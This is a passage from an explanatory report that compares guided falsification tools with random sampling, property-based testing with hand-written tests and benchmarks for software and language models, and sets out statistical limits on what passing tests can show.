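Some reversals could be due to chance, since the results include more than a hundred comparisons between a tool and the baseline. But ARIsTEO also had trouble with AT6b in 2025, when it succeeded six times out of ten. ForeSee succeeded only twice on CC2 that year, so its failure in 2026 wasn't due to chance either.

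### The input format can matter more than the search

On AT51, the first-gear rule, random sampling needed fewer simulations than CRLFal when both used the fixed format. Both succeeded all ten times, with random sampling averaging 20.5 simulations and CRLFal 40.7. The free-form table shows CRLFal succeeding ten times and random sampling only once, but CRLFal's team targeted only the fixed-format track, and the table repeats its results from there.

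The shape of the inputs caused the difference. The fixed format lets the throttle jump, which probably makes the car change gear in ways that smooth pedal curves rarely cause. On AT51, switching formats helped random sampling far more than any optimiser in the fixed-format track did. An engineer who wants to improve a search might therefore start by trying different kinds of input.

FlexiFal's results in the free-form table also come from the fixed-format track, so they have the same problem. The fixed-format results are a better test of the search algorithms because every tool has to use the same kind of input.

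### Averages that leave out failures

The competition's averages are meant to include only successful searches, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. In the free-form track, ARIsTEO found a violation of the basic magnet requirement after 25.0 simulations on average, compared with 38.6 for random sampling. But it succeeded in only three searches, while random sampling succeeded in all ten.

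A fairer measure divides all the simulations used, including those in failed searches, by the number of violations found. If each of ARIsTEO's seven failed searches used its full 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO needed about 3,500 simulations per violation. The figure for random sampling remains 38.6.

By this measure, ATheNA and GLLMPro also did not do noticeably better than random sampling on AT6b. Each succeeded nine times and failed once. With the failure included, they needed about 460 and 483 simulations per violation, compared with 472 for random sampling. Their reported averages of 294 and 317 are lower because they leave out the failure. CRLFal still needed only 53.

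At least one tool's averages seem to follow a different rule. ConBO-LS succeeded once on CC4, but its reported mean is 1,387 simulations and its median is 1,500. The mean and median of a single success would be equal, so these figures must include failures. In the 2025 report, FReaK's average on another requirement was 1,724, above the limit of 1,500.

Ten searches are also too few to distinguish methods with similar averages. The number of random simulations needed to find a first violation varies so much that an average over ten searches is typically off by about a third. ATheNA's average of 131 simulations on AT6a is therefore not clearly better than random sampling's 157.

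Even with these corrections, the strongest guided tools beat random sampling on most requirements. In the fixed-format track, CRLFal needed fewer simulations per violation than random sampling on 13 of the 16 requirements it attempted. FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, did so on 15 of 19. This count leaves out AFC27, a fuel-control requirement that random sampling reportedly never violated. That result is probably a mistake, because three guided tools violated the requirement after fewer than six simulations on average, and a separate estimate in the same report suggests that more than half of the allowed inputs violate it.

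### Help from outside the search

Guided tools can also benefit from knowledge separate from their search algorithms. The results don't show that ATheNA's handmade measures gave it much of an unfair advantage. ATheNA and random sampling both always succeeded on 14 of the fixed-format requirements, and random sampling needed fewer simulations on nine of those. ATheNA never found a violation of AT1, although its measure for that requirement rewards high throttle and low brake.

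Khandait and colleagues report that some tools need tuning for each experiment, which can take a lot of time. The published simulation counts don't appear to include simulations used for tuning, such as those run to choose the size of FlexiFal's dataset by trial and error. Uniform random sampling needs no tuning once the input format is fixed.

ConBO-LS's shared budget for the ten transmission requirements isn't much of a handicap against random sampling, because a tester can also score each random drive against all ten. A single set of 1,500 random drives should violate about nine of the ten, based on the baseline's averages. ConBO-LS also averaged nine violated requirements per search in the fixed-format track. It violated the speed-limit requirement in half of its searches, which random sampling couldn't do, but it violated two of the AT6 requirements less reliably.

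The competition's validator replays the submitted inputs to check that they are within the allowed range and violate the requirement. It doesn't cover every benchmark, and several results have no confirmed count, including the baseline's results for the magnet and the pacemaker. Most of the known disagreements seem to be technical. In 2025, the validator rejected several counterexamples for the magnet that people inspected and found correct. It also rejected some fuel-control inputs because a file format had rounded a throttle angle up to a forbidden value.

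The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers dropped a wind turbine model because every tool violated its requirements in most trials. They also chose limits for the fuel-control model that made violations possible but "reasonably hard" to find. Removing easy problems excludes cases where random sampling is enough, so we can't tell from these benchmarks how often guided search would help on a typical system.

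### A tougher baseline

GLLMPro succeeded immediately on the speed limit because it used common knowledge about cars, not feedback from earlier drives. Uniform random sampling uses neither, so comparing a guided tool with it can't show whether knowledge or feedback made the tool better.

A baseline that tries extreme values without using feedback would help to separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of extreme values. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) proposes alternating between uniform random inputs and corner inputs, in which every value is at its minimum or maximum. This mixture did best on some easy problems and was sometimes more efficient than optimisation. Ramezani suggests that optimisers should have to beat this baseline.

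Harder problems still needed optimisation. Ramezani's own method, which searches along lines through the input space, generally did better on the benchmarks tested, but a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on small regions beat it on some of the hardest.

Ernst and colleagues describe the tool FalStar as another reasonable baseline. It starts with inputs that take extreme values and change only a few times, then gradually tries finer variations. The 2026 results include neither baseline, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage over random sampling came from feedback.

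### When cheap tests overtake clever ones

Counting simulations ignores the time a tool takes to choose each input. If a simulation takes *s* seconds and a guided tool spends *a* extra seconds on each choice, the tool is faster when

*N*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s* + *a*) < *N*<sub>*r*</sub>*s*,

where *N*<sub>*g*</sub> and *N*<sub>*r*</sub> are the numbers of simulations that the guided tool and random sampling need. On AT6b, CRLFal needed 53.3 and random sampling needed 472.2. CRLFal can therefore spend nearly eight times as long choosing an input as simulating it and still finish first.

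A language model can exceed such a limit. LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 simulations on AT6a, but at 82 seconds per step it would take about four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74.4 simulations in the free-form track, so it would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about 3.6 seconds. Random sampling can also run simulations on many machines at once, whereas a guided search usually has to wait for earlier results.

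Böhme and Paul analysed this trade-off for ordinary software in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*. They compared random testing with an idealised systematic method in which every test increases the tester's confidence in the program. Each systematic test takes longer because the method first has to analyse something, such as the code or the specification.

Suppose the inputs fall into *k* groups of equal size, and the program either handles every input in a group correctly or fails on all of them. An ideal method never tests the same group twice, so it covers 90% of the inputs after 0.9*k* tests. Random testing often returns to a group it has already tested, so it needs about 2.3*k* tests to cover as much. The ideal method is therefore faster only if each of its tests takes less than about 2.6 times as long as a random one.

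Böhme and Paul prove a more general limit that also allows for groups of different sizes. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to establish that the program works for 90% of its inputs, the systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test, or random testing is expected to reach the goal first. The limit depends almost entirely on how much confidence the tester wants.

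The factor of four doesn't apply directly to falsification, because the ideal method in this analysis avoids repetition but has no information about which groups are likely to fail. A robustness value can guide the search towards a violation, so the possible gain is much larger when violations are rare. For the speed limit, CRLFal would be worth using even if each drive took a hundred times as long as with random sampling.

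In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) propose starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once it is expected to find more errors per unit of time. The same plan makes sense for a simulator. A tester could run a few hundred random and corner inputs, score each one against every requirement, and then use guided search only on the requirements that are still unbroken. The random runs could serve as starting data for that search.

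### Spreading the tests out

*Adaptive random testing* is meant to improve on random sampling without using a score. It generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. The idea is that failing inputs often lie close together, so inputs near a passing test are less likely to fail.

Spreading tests out can improve on random sampling only to a limited extent, because it gives no information about where the failures are. Suppose the violations fill one of 100 equal blocks. Random sampling needs 100 tests on average to hit that block. A method that tries every block once, in random order, needs about 50.

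Comparing each candidate with every earlier test also takes time. With ten candidates per choice, 1,500 tests require about 11 million distance calculations. The calculations add little time if each simulation takes a minute, but they can take much longer than the tests themselves when the code runs in microseconds. In 2011, Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand argued that this extra time makes adaptive random testing impractical in most situations, and that the method finds failures only slightly more often than plain random testing when both run the same small number of tests.

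The robot tests in *FATE-VLA* point the same way, since choosing scenes only for their unfamiliarity barely helped.

### Learned and industrial systems

The basic magnet requirement gives the competition's clearest comparison of guided and random search on a learned controller, because its results include a random baseline in both tracks. In the fixed-format track, random sampling found a violation in every search but needed 277 simulations on average. The five guided tools with results also found one every time, and needed between 53 and 158. In the free-form track, random sampling needed 39 simulations and beat every guided tool that entered in 2026. But FReaK had needed 2.0 in 2025, so guidance can help there too.

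As with the gearbox, the input format made a large difference. The free-form track lets the magnet's target change more often, so each run is more likely to include a change the controller handles badly.

Guided search has had mixed results on larger learned systems. Predicting failures from earlier runs helped a lot in *FATE-VLA*, but favouring customer strategies that had already worked helped little in AgenTest.

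Evidence from industry is harder to find. *Random Testing*, a theoretical review, notes several successful real-world applications and concludes that random testing is viable in some practical situations. Ramezani adds that engineers have used QuickCheck to test large software systems. These examples show that random testing can be useful in practice, but not whether guided search would have found the same faults sooner.

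The studies also count different things. A competition search usually stops at the first violation, so its results measure how quickly a tool finds one, not how many it could find. *FATE-VLA* counts every failing scene, but 50 failing scenes might all come from the same weakness, such as difficulty grasping one kind of object. A search that favours scenes like those that failed before is more likely to find the same weakness again. To learn whether guided search finds more *faults*, researchers would have to group the failures by cause and count the groups.

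## Does testing against properties beat hand-written tests and benchmarks?

The falsification competition compares ways of searching for violations of the same property. It can't show whether writing the property was better than writing down some inputs and the right answer for each. There is good evidence that properties catch faults in ordinary software that such tests miss, but estimates of the gain range from enormous to almost nothing. Nobody seems to have run a fair comparison for large language models.

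### Planting faults in ordinary code

Researchers usually measure how good tests are by planting faults in the code. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if they pass on the original code but fail on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants they catch.

*Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2025) gives the example of a function that computes the absolute value of a number by returning *x* if *x* ≥ 0 and −*x* otherwise. If a mutant changes the condition to *x* = 0, a hand-written test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes. A property-based test that the function returns *x* for every *x* ≥ 0 fails as soon as it tries 1, because the mutant returns −1.

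In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on 40 projects. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. A unit test checks one small piece of code, usually on inputs the developer chose.

This ratio is per test, and projects usually have far more unit tests than property-based tests. If 1,000 unit tests catch one mutant each and ten property-based tests catch 50 each, the unit tests still catch twice as many in total. The ratio also doesn't account for how long each test takes to write and run, so it doesn't show that an hour spent on properties is 50 times as productive as an hour spent on unit tests.

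Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. The first 20 inputs exposed 76% of the mutants that the property-based tests caught, although Hypothesis tries 100 by default. This is probably because many mutants give wrong results on a large share of inputs. Twenty random inputs have an 88% chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in ten. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 2%, and even 100 inputs raise it only to about 10%. Twenty inputs would be too few for something like the car's speed limit, which 15,000 random drives failed to break.

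Property-based tests that look for exceptions, check that a collection contains something, or check the type of a result were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. This may be partly because the tests were measured against mutants, and a small arbitrary change to code often makes it crash or return the wrong kind of value. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites evidence that mutation scores correlate only weakly with the ability to catch real faults when test suites are the same size.

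### The same checks on more inputs

Glock and colleagues found a much smaller gain. Their tool, Teralizer, automatically turns Java unit tests into property-based tests. It follows the path a test takes through the code, works out which other inputs take the same path and what the code should return for them, and tests many of those inputs. In a set of widely used Java utilities, the developers' own tests already caught 80.35% of mutants, and converting them added only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points. Converting tests that another program had generated added 1 to 4 points. In a later evaluation, *Teralizer* (2026), the tool kept only 7.2% of the 21,478 tests it had converted, because it discards those that catch no additional mutants.

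The two results are compatible. Teralizer adds inputs to an existing check, but it can't add a new requirement, such as that decoding an encoded value must return the original. Ravi and Coblenz measured properties that people had written, which often state new requirements. The comparison is loose because the languages and projects differ, but it suggests much of the value comes from the requirement rather than the number of inputs.

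Some testers doubt that random inputs are worth much. *Why Property Testing Finds Bugs Unit Testing Does Not* quotes a 2021 complaint by the software tester Brian Marick that people now think random generation is "cooler than finding the most telling inputs".

Another example from Glock and colleagues shows what he means. A function pays a salesperson a tenth of their sales if half the sales is at least the target, and a twentieth if they only just meet the target. A mutant changes "at least" to "more than". A tester who tries sales of 2,000 with a target of 1,000 catches the fault, because the bonus is 100 instead of 200. If a generator draws both numbers at random from 1 to 10,000, only about one pair in 10,000 exposes it. The property is correct, but it needs a generator that favours boundary cases or a person who adds one by hand.

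### How much the generator matters

In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the properties fixed and measured the effect of the generator. They planted faults by hand in several programs and paired each fault with a property it violates. Each pair was a task, and a method solved it if it found the fault within 60 seconds in all ten attempts.

Many of the tasks involved binary search trees, which store smaller keys to the left of each key and larger keys to the right. In Haskell, a hand-written generator that produced only valid inputs solved all 167 tasks. A generic QuickCheck generator, which builds random structures and discards the invalid ones, failed on 43. It did not reliably detect about a quarter of the faults, even though the properties were correct.

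Larger inputs sometimes made faults harder to detect. In one mutant, the delete function removes a key only if that key is at the top of the tree. The property test deletes two keys in both orders and checks that the results match. It detects the fault only if one key is at the top and the other takes its place after the deletion, which is less likely in a large tree.

SmallCheck, a tool that tries inputs systematically rather than at random, solved 17 more tasks when the properties took their trees as the last inputs instead of the first, a change few developers would expect to matter.

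Generators also cause trouble in everyday work. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, read 213 questions about Hypothesis on a programmers' forum and found that 37% concerned generating inputs. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 4% of Python developers mentioned using Hypothesis and 53% mentioned the unit-testing tool pytest. Property-based testing may help an average team much less than it helps experts.

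### A trial with AI agents as the testers

Jing and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which agents looked for planted bugs in Python libraries. Each agent had the same documentation and up to 60 minutes per problem. One prompt asked for a test that fails because of a bug, and the agents wrote ordinary tests on chosen inputs. The other prompt told them to write property-based tests that covered the documented requirements. The table gives the average share of bugs that five of the models found.

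| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 tended to stop after one bug, which probably explains most of its large gain. Sonnet 4.6 wrote many tests under both prompts, so its smaller gain of 6.7 points is a better comparison. The researchers also selected bugs that suit property-based testing, so the gain on typical bugs might be smaller.

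One reason properties help may be that they usually don't need an expected answer. In a sample of bugs missed under the open-ended prompt, 59% of the misses came from tests whose expected answer was wrong.

### CheckList and what followed

The best-known user studies for language software come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList. A tester using CheckList goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or names. For each one, the tester writes metamorphic relations and simple cases with known answers. Templates turn each idea into many test cases.

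Eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that judged whether two questions were duplicates. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from about five to about 200 but added less than one bug on average, so most of the gain came from knowing what to test. The groups were small, and the participants graded the severity of their own findings.

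In a separate session, a Microsoft team used CheckList to find new bugs in a commercial sentiment model that the team had already tested extensively. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that another round of testing without CheckList would have found fewer bugs.

Researchers then automated more of the work. In 2022 Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person decides which to pursue. They reported that it made users five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as they were with existing approaches. LLMORPH later removed the need for a person. When Cho and colleagues tested it, in 11% of cases metamorphic tests flagged a failure that labelled data missed, though this figure is not adjusted for false alarms. Metamorphic tests also pass many wrong answers, so they are better used alongside labelled data than in place of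 it.

### What a high benchmark score can hide

Benchmarks can also test whether a model still answers correctly when a question changes slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

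The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

Some drop was inevitable, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. Much of the drop could therefore come from asking more than once, whether or not the questions change. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested repetition alone by asking models the same questions about satellite records three times. When all three answers had to be right, the six leading models lost 2.4 points on one group of questions and 6.8 on another.

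Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, so its failure rates don't measure how often models fail on such questions in general.

The exam shows that a score based on one try per prompt is a poor guide to whether a model is reliably right. But it doesn't show that property-based testing is better than a benchmark, because the exam is itself a benchmark, with a fixed list of prompts and right answers supplied by people. The experiment also includes no search for violations to compare the exam with.

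*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of what a consistency property can add. Models called Jev answered 731 ten-option questions, each presented in eight ways. Their accuracy varied by only about 2 percentage points across presentations. But of the questions they first answered correctly, they missed 28.0% to 29.5% in at least one other presentation. A metamorphic relation that compares the answers to each question would reveal this inconsistency, which a tester who compared only the scores might miss.

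### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would give two groups of testers the same model and the same total budget. One group would write properties and generate inputs, while the other wrote tests by hand or explored freely. The budget would have to include the time spent writing properties and investigating false alarms, as well as the cost of running the model.

Reviewers who didn't know which group had reported each failure would then confirm the failures, sort them by cause and grade their severity. Without severity grades, a wrong answer caused by stray spaces would count as much as an $8,872 booking cancelled without confirmation.

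No published study of a large language model appears to meet all these conditions. The CheckList study used equal time, the same model and severity grades, but its reviewers weren't blinded, and BERT, the model it tested, is tiny by current standards. Jing and colleagues used equal time limits and automatic scoring, but they used language models to test Python libraries rather than testing the models themselves.

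Planting faults would make such a trial easier, because researchers would know what each group missed as well as what it found. For example, they could delete a few rules from a customer-service agent's instructions, confirm that the agent now breaks them, and see which group notices.

### Failures nobody thought to specify

The main argument for open-ended exploration is that a property can detect only the failures it describes. A search for drives in which the car's speed exceeds 120 would miss one in which the car rolled backwards, but a person watching the simulation would notice it at once. A language model can go wrong in so many ways that no list of properties is likely to cover them all.

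*Humanity's First Exam* began with unstructured exploration. Kelly and colleagues based its first categories on widely shared social-media posts of new models making elementary mistakes. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is still looking for such mistakes through a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models fail.

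The Python experiment provides some evidence that open-ended testing finds different faults from property-based testing. With the property-based prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Including the bugs it found at least that often with the open-ended prompt raised the total to 95.1%. Extra runs of any kind would probably have found some more bugs, but adding the open-ended runs raised the total more than adding any other model's property-based runs did.

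The results of exploration depend heavily on the tester, and a striking failure may be rare. A tester can check how common a failure is by turning it into a property. For example, after seeing an airline agent charge Bob for Alice's bag, a tester could write the rule that only the owner of a booking may change it, then generate requests for seat changes, refunds and upgrades to see how widely the agent breaks the rule.

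## What can be inferred when a search finds no violation?

In the 2026 falsification competition, no tool found a violation of the steam condenser's pressure requirement, although FReaK had found one easily in 2025. So a search that finds no violation doesn't show that none exists. It can still support weaker conclusions, depending on how the inputs were chosen.

For the speed limit, the strongest conclusion would be that no allowed pedal pattern takes the car to 120. Only a proof or a test of every input can establish this. A weaker conclusion is that few allowed patterns break the limit. The fraction that do is the *violation volume*. A third possible conclusion, that real drivers will rarely break the limit, concerns the *failure probability*, which is the chance that an input drawn from actual use violates the property.

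The failure probability can be large even when the violation volume is small. Full throttle with no braking takes up a tiny part of the input space, but drivers joining a motorway may use it every day. A large violation volume can also come with a small failure probability, because much of the space consists of patterns that hardly anyone would use, such as heavy throttle and heavy braking at once.

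### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs violates the property, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently. They all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To reach confidence *c*, the tester rules out every value of *p* that would make this probability less than 1 − *c*. The largest value left solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *c*, so the upper bound on *p* is

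1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, 300 passes give a bound of about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how a utility company applied this to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The design allowed at most one failure per 1,000 shutdown demands. With *n* = 4,603 and *c* = 0.99, the bound is just under 0.001, so 4,603 demands without a failure are enough.

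This bounded the failure probability because the utility had a simulator that could generate demands representative of real operation. The same number of passes on inputs drawn uniformly from the allowed range would bound the violation volume instead. Both bounds also require the tester to judge each run correctly.

The 99% means that a system that fails at least once per 1,000 demands would pass such a test at most 1% of the time. The test result alone doesn't show that the system has a 99% chance of being good enough, because that conclusion also requires a prior belief about the failure probability. Littlewood and Wright calculate that 4,602 passes are enough if the tester initially considers every value equally likely.

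Good systems often fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 demands on average is twice as reliable as the design requires, but it has only a 10% chance of handling all 4,603 without a failure. Littlewood and Wright argue that fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero can be too lenient, because an early failure is a bad sign and even a poor system will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. They instead count every demand so far and require a total of 6,635 if the system has failed once. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. This rule assumes that the repair introduces no new fault.

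### The speed limit after 15,000 random drives

Khandait and colleagues reported 15,000 random drives for the fixed format, and none broke the speed limit. With 95% confidence, the violation volume is therefore at most 1 − 0.05<sup>1/15,000</sup>, or about 0.02%.

Yet full throttle without braking breaks the limit, taking the car to 120.2 in the simulation by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. They used smooth pedal curves, but holding a pedal constant gives the same input in either format.

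The two results are compatible because violations make up so little of the space. If only one random drive in 100 million breaks the limit, as in the earlier example, a sample of 15,000 has a 0.015% chance of including such a drive. Lowering the bound to one in 100 million would take about 300 million passing drives.

*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for a simulated F-16 aircraft that must avoid the ground. None of 250,000 random simulations with a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet ended in a crash, although the lowest pass cleared the ground by only 0.07 feet. A guided search with the same total number of simulations, split into 50 runs, found crashes in four of the runs. The random simulations still correctly limited the violation volume to at most about 0.0012%, and the guided search estimated it at about 0.0003%.

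### An even chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied systems that run continuously. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the assessor starts with no idea what it is. If the system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

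*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000.

For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By this formula, a tester would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that the next billion hours will also be failure-free.

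A similar formula applies to separate tests. If every failure probability seems equally likely at the start, then after *n* passes the chance that the next *m* tests also pass is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 passes, the reactor software has an 82% chance of handling its next 1,000 demands. Raising this to 99% would take about 99,000 passes in total. Littlewood and Wright argue that requirements should state the chance of handling a given number of future demands, because people want to know whether a system will get through its working life without failing. A bound of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is higher, and doesn't limit how much higher.

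### Starting from a belief

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests, but the conclusion then depends heavily on that trust. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand hours. The assessor must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

A good record with earlier products supports only modest confidence in the next one. Suppose the last ten products built by the same method all met their targets. If the assessor had no initial opinion of the method and treats the products as alike, the chance that the next one will meet its targets is 11/12, or about 92%.

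Assessors also find it hard to express a belief as a complete probability distribution without adding details that no evidence supports. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Of all the distributions that fit those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that this prevents dangerously optimistic claims.

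Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands and has no other opinion about it. The requirement is at most one failure in 1,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After *n* passes, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

0.9 × 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.9 × 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.1 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>).

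This reaches 99% confidence after 2,663 passes instead of 4,602. If the assessor had been 90% sure only that the failure rate was within the required one in 1,000, no number of passes would guarantee more than 90% confidence. The remaining 10% of the probability could lie on failure rates so close to the limit that testing would hardly ever distinguish them from acceptable ones.

### Failures that come in bursts

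All these calculations assume that one test's result doesn't affect the chance that the next one fails. Salako and Zhao use a model that drops this assumption by adding a second number, the probability that one failure immediately follows another.

A system that fails on 1% of demands, ten times the reactor's limit, has about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of passing 4,603 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If instead each failure is followed by another 99% of the time and the overall rate is still 1%, the failures come in bursts of about 100, with about 9,900 passes between bursts. The system then has a 62% chance of passing all 4,603 tests.

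Simulated drives are independent if each starts from the same state with freshly drawn inputs. Track tests run on one day in the same weather may not be independent, and neither may tests of an agent that keeps its memory between tasks. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how likely such dependence seems, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

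### Why a guided search needs another argument

A guided search uses earlier results to choose new inputs, so its inputs are not independent draws from the allowed range and may all come from one small part of it.

The formula can greatly underestimate the violation volume. Ten ForeSee searches found no violation of CC2, a requirement on the gap between two cars. If they used all 15,000 simulations they were allowed, the formula would give a violation volume below 0.02%. But random sampling found a violation after 12.4 simulations on average, so the true volume is about 8%, roughly 400 times as high.

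Pedrielli and colleagues explain that guided searches are fast because they sample selectively, which also makes it hard to conclude anything when they find no violation. One solution is to search first and then run a separate set of random tests. In *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), a search produces a controller for a simulated robot, and the program then tests that controller in newly drawn scenarios. If the controller fails in any of them, the program adds those scenarios to its training set and searches again. If it passes them all, the program certifies with 99% confidence that the controller will violate its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios.

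By the formula above, this takes at least 459 passes, and Curcio and colleagues used well over 1,000. The certificate depends only on the new scenarios, so it doesn't matter how selective the search is. Curcio and colleagues ran the same kind of safety check on 25 published controllers, and 19 failed.

The claim that the humanoid robot controller "never falls regardless of its initial state" is too strong, because the certificate allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios. The 99% confidence also applies to each check separately, and the program may check several controllers before one passes. If it checks 20 controllers that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, there is up to an 18% chance that at least one passes a 459-scenario check. Requiring 99.95% confidence from each check would reduce this to about 1%, but each check would then need 757 passing scenarios instead of 459.

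A guided search's track record can also make its failure to find a violation some evidence that none exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a violation exists, and that the search would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. The 90% is hard to justify because it has to come from similar problems with known violations, and a tool's success can vary greatly between problems. For example, ForeSee failed every time on CC2 but always succeeded on AT53, the third-gear rule.

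### Estimating what the tests have not reached

Testers of ordinary software can also use their tests' coverage to estimate how much remains undiscovered. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) define *residual risk* as the probability that the next test reveals a bug when no earlier test has. If a test can reveal a bug only by reaching new code, the residual risk is at most the probability that the next test reaches new code.

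The *Good–Turing estimator*, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, gives a figure for this. The estimate is the number of pieces of code that exactly one test has reached, divided by the number of tests. With ten such pieces after 1,000 tests, it is 1%. The reasoning is that if many pieces have been reached only once, there are probably others that haven't been reached at all.

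But pieces of code are not independent, because a test that enters a long path reaches everything along it. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the 100th test enters such a path for the first time, and the number of pieces reached only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate divides this number by the number of tests, so it rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their correction instead counts the tests that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the correction cut the median error in estimating the chance of reaching new code to about a fifth.

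The corrected estimate is still much higher than the actual risk of finding a bug. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 39 and 348 times the actual risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the uncorrected estimate. Testers who rely on it will therefore continue longer than necessary, which is safer than stopping too early.

Guided testing can lead to estimates that make a system look safer than it is. Coverage-guided tools build on any input that reaches new code, so the chance of finding something new keeps changing. One estimator of this chance, designed for such tools, gave values that were on average at least 100 times too low for every program. A corrected version of another estimator gave values that were typically about 30 times too high.

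These estimates may be of little use for the speed limit, because the simulator can run the same code whether the car reaches 119 or 121. A tester would have to count something more closely related to the requirement, such as combinations of speed range and gear.

### Part-X and the interval from zero to zero

Part-X is a guided search designed to find violations and estimate the violation volume. It divides the input space into boxes and fits a statistical model of the robustness value in each. It classifies a box as safe if the low end of the model's predicted range is positive throughout the box, and as violating if the high end is negative throughout. It splits undecided boxes in two and runs more simulations in them.

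Khandait and colleagues report a 95% interval for the violation volume of each requirement that Part-X tested, but don't analyse the results in depth. For AT52, the second-gear rule, the interval runs from zero to zero, even though all ten fixed-format searches found a violation. Rounding doesn't explain this, because the same table gives values as small as 0.000027.

The explanation is probably Part-X's definition of the volume. Pedrielli and colleagues define it as the part of the space where the fitted models predict a negative value, not as the share of simulations that violated the requirement. A model may predict negative values only in a tiny area around each violation found. Part-X evaluates its models at a limited number of random points, and if no point falls in such an area, it estimates the volume as zero.

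The 2021 paper calculates its intervals from the variation between repeated runs. If the competition does the same, ten estimates of exactly zero would give an interval from zero to zero. That interval would be consistent with the violations found, because a few single points have no volume.

It contradicts the random sampling results in the same report. The table compares the two for five fixed-format requirements. The random sampling figures include failed searches, each counted as the full 1,500 simulations.

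| Requirement | Violations in random simulations | Estimated volume | Part-X's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
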